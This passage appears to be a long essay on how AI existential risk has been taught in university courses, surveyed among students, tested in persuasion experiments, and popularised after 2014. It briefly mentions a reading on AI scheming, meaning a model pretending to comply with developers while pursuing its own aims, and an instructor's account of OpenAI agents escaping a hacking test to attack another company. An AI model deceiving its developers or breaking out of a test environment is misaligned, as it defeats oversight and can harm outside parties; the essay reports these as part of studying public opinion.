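### Where teaching ends

Even if Anders was testing persuasion, he may still have been wrong to do this to a class. His students were supposed to be learning to assess arguments, and he used methods on them that he himself called non-rational.

The aim alone doesn't make it indoctrination. Biology teachers want their students to believe in evolution, and few people think they should hide it. A better test is whether the method would have worked just as well if the conclusion were false. The film clips would have, since the right music can make a class uneasy about something harmless. The chess exercise is different, at least in part, because the students' first plan really had a gap, and they could see it without trusting Anders.

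Anders also gave his students a rule for evaluating arguments. If they could find no flaw, they should take more time, and if they still found none, they should consider that there might be none, in which case the conclusion had to be true, whatever it was. This is logically correct, but it can mislead in a classroom, because failing to find a flaw in a week or two is poor evidence that there isn't one. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, since he must always first reach the place the slow one has just left. Most students cannot say straight away what is wrong with this argument, but they are right to go on believing that fast runners overtake slow ones.

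In Anders's defence, neutrality might have seemed irresponsible if he sincerely expected his students to die. A doctor who sees signs of a serious illness does not present a balanced case for and against treatment. But a patient can get a second opinion, and doctors usually read the same scan the same way, whereas specialists disagreed about AGI in 2011 and still do.

A commenter on a later course suggested that teachers address this by helping students distinguish between facts that hardly anyone disputes, views that the teacher holds firmly but a colleague might think crazy, and best guesses. A teacher who does this can still argue hard for one side.

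### The courses of the 2020s

By 2021, a philosophy student could encounter the argument that advanced AI is dangerous in the second week of an ordinary course. LaCroix (2021) assigned the chapter on the superintelligent will from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that week, under the heading "The Control Problem".

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, describes the course that the comment was about. The course lasted fifteen weeks. Its instructor expected students from many subjects who knew nothing about how AI works, and spent the first three weeks on that. Students then read Ord on existential risk, Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk, Omohundro on the drives that AI systems would share, and Bostrom on orthogonality, followed by Chalmers on the singularity. The readings included none of the eight papers in Anderson's 1964 anthology. The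 course spent one week on machine consciousness, which would once have filled much of it.

No week covered the case against the danger, and several commenters pointed this out. One suggested adding articles by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who rejects the fear. Another said that there was little to do with bad arguments except report them, and that doing this too often would feel like gloating. This reply dismissed the opposing case too quickly, because Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis was already available as a working paper, and students could have read it in the same week as Chalmers.

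The instructor also planned to recommend a further course in AI safety near the end of term, and hoped some students would consider a career in the field. Chemistry teachers also recommend chemistry, but their students have usually heard from other people that it is useful. Eleni Angelou (2025) later taught a closely related online course at Queens College in New York, which covered the "possibility and likelihood" of an intelligence explosion.

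Clay's course *AI and the Future of Humanity*, taught at the University of North Carolina in the fall of 2023, covered a wider range of topics. Students considered whether people have moral obligations towards AI, whether virtual reality is real, and whether someone could survive death by uploading their mind. Clay also asked how to minimise the existential risk of AI, which presupposes that there is a risk. But another of his questions was whether we should care about humanity surviving into the far future at all, which few courses on safety would treat as open.

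A course description can be more alarming than the course. In the description of *AI, Philosophy, and Society*, a 2026 course at the University of Florida, Grant told students they would explore why so many experts developing chatbots are "concerned that they might destroy humanity", and how to prevent this. In the second lecture, students read OpenAI on scheming, which roughly means that an AI pretends to go along with its developers while pursuing its own aims. But they then read Turing and an article by two critics who called an earlier language model a "bloviator" with no idea what it is talking about, and most of the next weeks covered privacy, fairness, weapons, work and love. Students read Chalmers on the singularity and the control problem in March, in a unit called "The far future".

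Grant differed most from Anders in how students were marked. Each student wrote two essays defending a position of their own, and earned marks for understanding, critical engagement and clear writing, but not for reaching a particular conclusion. A student who thought the danger was nonsense could therefore earn full marks, but would have to say which part of Chalmers's argument was wrong. Teaching staff also chose students at random to explain their essays aloud and answer questions from the class.

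Teachers still raise the older questions. In *Philosophy of AI*, Vogt (2024) planned a seminar that began with value alignment, meaning how to give AI systems the right values, and then spent five weeks on whether they can have beliefs, reason, lie or be responsible for anything. A class at the University of Chicago's Divinity School discussed the fear itself, according to UChicago News' *Golems, Angels and AI*. To explain why so many stories have creatures that destroy their makers, the students suggested punishment for playing God or the fear of being replaced.

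### Laughing at the end of the world

The best-known course of this kind was also at Chicago, but it was not a philosophy course. An astrophysicist and a sociologist taught it to undergraduates and graduate students. *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024) started with nuclear war and later covered climate, disease, misinformation and AI. Students could therefore compare AI with dangers that have a longer record, which is roughly the comparison Anders's critics had asked for.

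The journalist Rivka Galchen watched the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton speak to the class by video in January 2024. Hinton, who was 76, cheerfully told them that he had timed his life perfectly and was going to die before the end. They laughed. When somebody asked whether safeguards on AI would work, he advised them to be 76, and they laughed again. They may still have been afraid, since people laugh even at funerals, and Hinton was being funny.

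Holz insisted, according to Newswise, that he and Evans had not come in "with an agenda". He did worry about the effect on students, and told the University of Chicago Magazine that one of the big challenges was to inform people "without leaving them despondent". For their final project, students made a modest object from a future world, and one produced a recipe for clean water. The magazine's writer concluded that many students seemed to leave with hope. This may be true, but a university magazine is likely to prefer that ending, and the assignment ruled out the gloomiest answer by assuming a future in which people still exist.

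Teachers in philosophy departments have published less about how their students react. One who used Chalmers, Ord and Bostrom in an introductory course asked the class to treat the singularity as a thought experiment rather than make forecasts. This gave students something to argue about whether they found the risk plausible or couldn't make sense of it. In their final essays, about an ideal future, many seemed concerned about technology and wanted people to think philosophically about it. The teacher didn't measure any of this, though, and the students may have written what they thought a philosophy teacher would like.

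### Harvard undergraduates in 2024

Better figures exist for students in general. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) invited every Harvard undergraduate to answer questions in April 2024. Of the 326 who did, 273 passed a check that they were reading the questions. About 40% of those 273 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, wording taken from a public statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and others.

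The students could also write down their biggest concerns about AI in their own words. Nine answers were about extinction and 44 were about job loss. Naming extinction without a prompt suggests, more than quickly agreeing with a statement does, that the student was already thinking about it.

Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement. If the class made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in 200 surveys. The class may not have caused the gap, because students who already take AI seriously are more likely to sign up for one, just as experts who worry may be more likely to read about safety. Men also seemed more likely to agree than women, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

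The sample leaned towards computer science and other technical subjects, whose students were probably more willing to open a survey about AI. Two of the four authors belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which helped with the survey and whose members have a view on the question. The 40% figure is still useful, but it may be somewhat high for Harvard as a whole, and it isn't evidence about students at less selective universities.

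Hirabayashi and colleagues asked for each student's field but gave no separate figure for philosophy, and the teachers' reports don't give one either. This evidence therefore cannot show whether philosophy students fear AGI more than chemistry students do. Even Anders's study is not strictly about philosophy students, because people in a philosophy class often have a different main subject.

### Students of 2026, afraid of something else

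An American instructor who writes on LessWrong as dvd described students taking global politics courses at a public university in the spring and summer of 2026. Few had written code. They had read about AI risk, heard lectures on it, and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Every student handed in written views before class, volunteers discussed them, and dvd reported where most of the group seemed to agree. The account also draws on a workshop for a student organisation. It is detailed, but readers can't work out from it what percentage of students held each view.

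These students were frightened. Many raised their hands to agree that they would personally starve to death because of economic changes from AI. They worried that someone would let an incompetent system run a nuclear power plant. They also wanted a pause, mainly in the use of AI, so people would have time to change their career plans.

They did not fear an AI with aims of its own. They called that science fiction, and some suspected AI companies of encouraging the idea to distract people from job losses or to escape blame for bad products, as if Ford sold cars with faulty brakes and then complained about "rogue cars". They also did not believe that the companies' leaders were sincere about the danger, reasoning that nobody would build something they expected to kill everyone. But a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and is sure that a competitor will go ahead anyway, could build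 it and still be sincere.

The students thought it would be good news if the leaders did believe in the danger, because executives might stop to save their own lives even if they wouldn't stop for the sake of other people's jobs.

The students mainly argued that AI wants nothing, because a chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt, and then it does what that person asked. This describes the chatbots they had used for homework quite well, but it is less convincing for a system that works for a long time on one instruction. Anders's chess machine also does nothing until somebody gives it a goal, and all the trouble comes from how it then pursues that goal. The students replied that such a system would check in after a while and stop when told. That is a prediction about how engineers will build and train these systems, and it does not follow from the fact that a chatbot waits for a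 prompt.

The students' second argument was that any system clever enough to extract iron from human blood to make paperclips would be clever enough to know that nobody had asked for this. It probably would know, but knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. A good tax lawyer understands exactly what the legislators intended and still uses the loophole. The instructor suspected that many students assumed a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what is right and do it, which is close to the view that Chalmers found in Kant.

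In the summer, dvd told a class that OpenAI's agents had escaped their closed system during a hacking test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. None of the students had heard of it. They responded that OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had hacked. They had a point. As dvd acknowledged, a break-in is less surprising from a system told to hack than from one taking a physics exam. But attacking an outside company was not part of the test, which counts against the view that AI only does what people tell it to do.

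Reactions differ between classes. Another teacher at a state university replied that the arguments for existential risk had convinced some students but that many others were sceptical. The teacher had assigned *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which takes the opposite view. Many students found the *AI 2027* scenario hard to believe.

The two reports are not enough to conclude that students have become harder to frighten since 2011. Anders was trying to frighten his classes and measured a change, while dvd described opinions after ordinary teaching and had no earlier survey to compare them with. The students of 2026 had also grown used to AI. They had relied on chatbots for about three years, had noticed little improvement, and expected new versions to arrive much as new phones do. Seeing a chatbot get a reference wrong might also reduce the effect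 of a film about killer robots.

### Changing plans

Most of the changes students report concern work. At Harvard in 2024, about 55% said AI had changed how they thought about their future careers, and 20% said it had influenced which courses they took. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 wrote that AGI seemed to be approaching fast. The student considered dropping out or changing subject because graduates might face a fiercely competitive job market.

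Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left for a different reason. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She thought the way people are working towards AGI would probably lead to human extinction. Hers is a single case, and journalists pick such cases because they are unusual. Still, it is the kind of fear that Anders had hoped to produce. The computer science student could deal with a bad job market by learning a trade, and Hinton had advised the class at Chicago to consider plumbing, but a trade would not protect Blair from extinction.

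## Experiments on whether arguments and headlines make people more afraid

Anders had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change in his classes came from the arguments he taught. Later researchers tested arguments and headlines on blog readers, survey participants and the audience at a public lecture. Some of these studies had a comparison group that read something unrelated or nothing. Most of the changes the researchers measured were small.

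### Four essays and a placebo

In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander (2016) told readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, that he was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether any existing essays were better. He especially invited people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid to take part.

Which essay each reader saw depended on the last digit of their birth date. Four groups read different essays on the danger of AI, one of them a draft by Alexander. As a placebo, the fifth group read a piece by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, which was unrelated to AI risk. This method is nearly as good as assigning essays at random, because the day of the month on which people were born has no obvious connection to how much they fear AI. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about 70% of readers said they finished their essay.

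His main question, chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered it both before and after reading, and Slate Star Codex reported an average rise of 0.5 points. After reading, all five groups averaged between 5 and 6, so readers of even the most persuasive essay averaged less than a point above the placebo group. The difference between the AI essays and the placebo was statistically significant, but the differences among the four AI essays were not.

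Readers also rated separate steps in the argument. Their rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humans from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays emphasised different steps, but Alexander found little sign that readers moved most on the steps their own essay emphasised. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. People who just wanted to be agreeable might have done the same.

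Some people who thought hostile AI was likely were not very concerned about it. One reader of the data found four people who gave the top rating to the chance of human-level AI within a century, to its turning hostile and to its winning, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another reader pointed out that the question about hostility was about what would happen without any particular effort to prevent it, so these people may have expected somebody else to prevent it.

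A month later, *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (Alexander, 2016) asked the participants to answer again without reading anything. Average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, leaving roughly two thirds of the original gain. The form at first had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which about half of the placebo group needed, but Alexander fixed this after a reader complained.

However, 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If the essays irritated some readers and those readers were less likely to come back, the effect would seem to last longer than it did. The dropout cannot explain the original rise, which happened in one sitting.

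The experiment's main weakness is its sample. About 60% of the participants already knew the debate at least fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. Those who knew a little about it became 0.8 points more concerned, but the difference from the overall average could be due to chance. Many participants also admired the writer who ran the experiment, and he had told them he was interested in persuasion. One of them wondered whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran it.

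### Counterarguments, sliders and music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or become "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

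In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates averaged 24%, but the median was 11%, because some people gave much higher figures. AI Impacts called the polls small and scrappy and did not check the data carefully for errors.

In the first round, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged, although many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed the decreases to the counterarguments printed under each argument. For example, one argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that people who gain much more power may choose a future that most others would consider catastrophic. The counterarguments below it are that human values might be fairly similar, and that the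 same worry applies to anything that gives people power. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later rounds, estimates rose on average.

This comparison is weak evidence because it is between separate rounds, and the first was tiny. If the effect is real, a course that spends a week on the critics could leave its students less worried than one that doesn't. But the counterarguments also came last. A reader suggested following each one with a response, which might reverse the effect again or roughly cancel it.

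How often people changed their estimates also depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates much more often, in both directions. That may be because someone who chose 37% the first time and doesn't remember it will find it hard to land on 37% again, even if their opinion hasn't changed.

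People who chose a range by clicking a button changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number, even though buttons should hide changes within a range, such as from 8% to 20%. The people who used buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

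The average rise depends on how the pollsters convert each range of probabilities that people could choose into a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends), which counts 5–25% as about 11%, whereas the ordinary midpoint is 15%.

Other researchers have found that the format of a question can have a far larger effect. College graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages, the median fell to about one in 15 million. A rise of 1.3 points means little if asking the question differently can change the answers this much.

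One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked ninth for raising estimates but third for being compelling. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 on the scale for how compelling they were.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post suggested that people found the decoy compelling because it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and the survey asked only how compelling it was. That explanation is simpler than supposing that people can't tell an argument from a decoy. Each argument also had only about 45 readers in the main round, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

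The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It included 5% as an example of what experts believe. Most participants had probably started with a higher estimate, so if they trusted the experts, they had a reason to lower it.

Arguments about dangerous tools, people misusing power, and events moving too fast raised estimates the most, while those about machines as rival agents raised them less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find ways to mobilise the public. They also concluded that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, engage people more than extinction does.

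### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department moderated the discussion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the audience's answers before and after, so Soares was helping to measure his own effect on the audience.

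Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions afterward. Estimates rose despite the counterarguments, perhaps because Soares could answer them, whereas nobody answered the ones in the first AI Impacts poll.

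About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. These 89 chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% in the first survey to 56.9% in the second. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

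Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a 20-point rise, and a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
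| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had given similar estimates before the event. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, while the self-described experts had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow the objections, but only two of the ten lowered their estimates, so there may be no real difference to explain. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who came away feeling ignorant might have been more likely to describe themselves as newcomers.

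The study has no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who took both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates whom Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement, but only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them.

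Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a good speaker can make an audience more confident of a claim whether or not it is true.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to frightening people about extinction even if it works. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The critics mean harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some add that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do.

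This criticism makes causal claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* analyzes a version in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. Even if the alarm did increase investment, people would not necessarily pay less attention to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the criticism that concerns individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the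 style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three or four tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

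If the critics were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The strongest support for the critics came from the second experiment, where ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

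These results show no consistent distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title. People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the paper, in which she called such talk "sci-fi doom".

The main weakness of the experiments is that participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and a regulator that hires people to study takeover by machines can't spend the same money on studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. They also can't show the effects of years of news coverage,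 because participants saw only five headlines in one sitting.

### Effects on different scales

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What people rated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 3,627 | Earlier answers, and readers of an unrelated essay | Concern about AI risk, 1 to 10 | +0.5 points |
| AI Impacts, main round | about 500 | Earlier answers, and an argument about music | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 percentage points |
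| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Earlier answers only | Similar probability, if companies proceed unimpeded | +6.4 percentage points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | 3,000 | People who read no headlines | AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 4,800 | People who read no headlines | The same, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 | +0.25 and +0.31 points |

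Converting all of these changes into percentages and averaging them would be misleading. Half a point of concern is not equivalent to five percentage points of probability, since either can change without the other. The capability question measures something else again, and Hoes and Gilardi came to think that it might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

Changing only the scale can also change the result. In the third experiment, a change of 0.25 points is about 6% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, while 0.31 points is about 3% of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. Researchers often adjust for different scales by dividing each change by the spread of the answers. This would put the numbers in the same units, but the participants would still have answered different questions.

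The two studies that asked for probabilities are the most alike, but the Harvard audience's initial estimates were about twice the average of the AI Impacts participants, and the audience spent an hour on the subject instead of reading one short argument. The larger change at Harvard may be due to the length of the session, the speaker, the people who came or the wide answer ranges.

### How much could be politeness?

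A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, shows how easily demand effects can arise. He gave 100 people one of four texts about the danger and asked how it had affected their concern, which practically invited them to say that the text had worked. Seventy-nine percent said they had become more concerned. The study had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives.

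Alexander's question was less leading, but his readers knew he was studying persuasion. If half of them answered one point higher out of politeness, the average would rise by 0.5. He had half the sample answer only after reading, so they had no earlier score to raise, and their results were much like those of the others. This makes it less likely that people deliberately added to a remembered score, but they could still have agreed with the writer out of politeness.

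The placebo only partly solves this, since many readers could tell that an essay about simulations was not meant to frighten them about AI. The Harvard study had no placebo, and people answered just after listening to Soares in person. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but do not remove.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing the researchers' aims changes people's answers. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, telling some people more than others about those aims. The extra information made little difference to the results, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons.

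A post on a statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses a less comforting explanation, that online participants may be too inattentive to work out what the researcher wants. Either way, the finding is some reassurance that the anonymous participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weren't answering to please the researchers. It is less reassuring about Alexander's fans or people sitting in front of Soares, who were paying attention and may have wanted to agree.

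Demand effects are a more likely explanation for the rise in fear than for the finding that the headlines did not distract participants from biased software. A participant who has just read five headlines about catastrophe can guess that the researchers expect more fear of catastrophe, but it is harder to guess that they also want to know whether fear of biased software has gone down.

### What a decisive experiment would need

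A better experiment would recruit people from the general public without mentioning AI in the invitation, then randomly assign them to read one of five texts of equal length. The first would make a good argument that AI is dangerous, and the second would add the best objections and replies. The third would describe another threat, such as an asteroid, just as vividly. If its readers became as worried about AI as readers of the first text, the cause would be general alarm. The fourth would argue that AI is dangerous in the same tone as the first, but with an obvious flaw in the reasoning. If it worried readers just as much, they would be responding to the tone. The fifth would be about something dull.

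The researchers would ask separately about emotion, probability, priority, policy and changes in how people live, and have participants type their estimates instead of using a slider. Participants could also divide a small sum of money between a charity working on existential risk and one working on present harms. This would test the distraction criticism properly, because giving more to one charity would leave less for the other.

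Researchers should ask follow-up questions a month and a year later, in a survey that appears unrelated. They could also check how readily participants give answers that make themselves look good. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, did this by checking whether participants had actually voted. It found that 28% of participants falsely said they had voted, but the estimated effects on political views were nearly the same for them as for those who answered honestly.

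Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, half of Alexander's effect, and that answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. They would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If a third of participants drop out before the follow-up, as in Alexander's experiment, they would have to recruit about 2,350 per group, or nearly 12,000 in all.

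A philosophy department could run a smaller version. A lecturer with many seminar groups could randomly assign some to study AGI in week three and the rest in week eight, then survey everyone in week five. Every student would eventually get the same lessons, and the groups still waiting would show how much opinions had changed without the lessons.

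## How the worry reached the general public after 2014

Experiments measure the effect of reading one essay or five headlines in a single sitting, but the public heard the argument that AI is dangerous repeatedly over twelve years. It came first from celebrities, then from AI researchers and company heads, and by 2026 from news reports of what AI systems had done. Each new source reached a larger audience, though not always with better evidence.

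Articles mentioning AI became much more common in the New York Times from late 2009, a few years before the celebrities spoke. Fast and Horvitz (2016) found this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by searching more than three million of the newspaper's articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs about AI. They also paid online workers to label the hopes and fears in those paragraphs. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

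The tripling is less impressive than it sounds because the workers found only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if only one of three workers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But they found a similar rise in the fear in comments on the web forum Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The fear was probably growing before 2014, but from a very low level.

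### Hawking and Musk

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* printed an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, and told readers that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in a single sentence.

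They also asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would simply promise to leave the lights on, but that people were treating AI in roughly that way. Because the aliens have announced their arrival, the comparison assumes that superior AI is coming, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

The authors complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and the first institute they named was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the centre's advisory board, which the biographies under the newspaper article did not mention. Hawking, the world's most famous physicist, was now bringing the public an argument that philosophers and mathematicians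 had developed over decades.

Hawking reached more people in December. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, an interviewer asked him about his new communication system, which predicted the words he might want next. He replied that simple AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself faster and faster while human evolution stayed slow. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, though few readers would have heard of him. He expected people to stay in charge for a long time.

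In October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He added that in stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon. Musk also called AI the biggest existential threat and wanted international regulation. By December, his and Hawking's comments and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

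Existential risk became the most commonly mentioned AI danger on Twitter only after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened that could explain this, so the warnings are the most likely cause.

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos studied how prestigious commentators presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and considered their knowledge of AI questionable. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Hawking and Musk as people who popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debates with little or no experience of programming AI.

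This criticism is fair to Musk and Hawking, but it leaves out Russell, whose knowledge of AI nobody questioned. It also matters less than it seems to, because knowing how to program a neural network doesn't tell anyone how nations would behave in an AI race or whether a cleverer machine could design a still cleverer one. Hawking's fame gave readers a reason to look at the argument, but they still had to judge it as they would have if they had read it in Good's work.

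### A mild letter and a stronger one

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge centre CSER, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. They included the three co-founders of DeepMind, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Tom Dietterich, who later refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and Margaret Boden, the editor of the 1990 anthology, also signed.

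The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mildly worded. It called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Someone worried only about software errors in cars could have signed it, so the 11,251 signatures it eventually gathered don't show how many people accepted the four-step argument. The letter mainly made the subject respectable. Journalists could no longer say that only outsiders worried about AI, and the institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed thirteen outlets that had covered the letter.

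On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of the kind the letter proposed, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In December he and other wealthy backers announced OpenAI, then a non-profit research project with promised funding of $1 billion. They presented it partly as a response to their worries about AI, though its own products later alarmed many people.

Press coverage of the subject grew steadily over the next few years. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles containing both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear upturn from around 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers. She probably undercounted the early coverage, because her search would miss an article that quoted Hawking on the end of the human race without using the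 phrase "existential risk".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people talked to a capable AI system for the first time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, whose signatories called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand prominent people signed within days, and nearly 34,000 people eventually did. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the request was far too weak, and argued in Time magazine for shutting down the largest training runs worldwide.

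The leading companies did not pause. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. The letter's signatories had asked companies to pause, which gave newspapers a dispute to report. The signatories in 2015 had asked for more research, which nobody had to oppose.

### Hinton and one sentence

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had spent decades developing the neural networks that systems like ChatGPT depend on, and he said he wanted to speak freely about the danger. He had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he no longer believed this.

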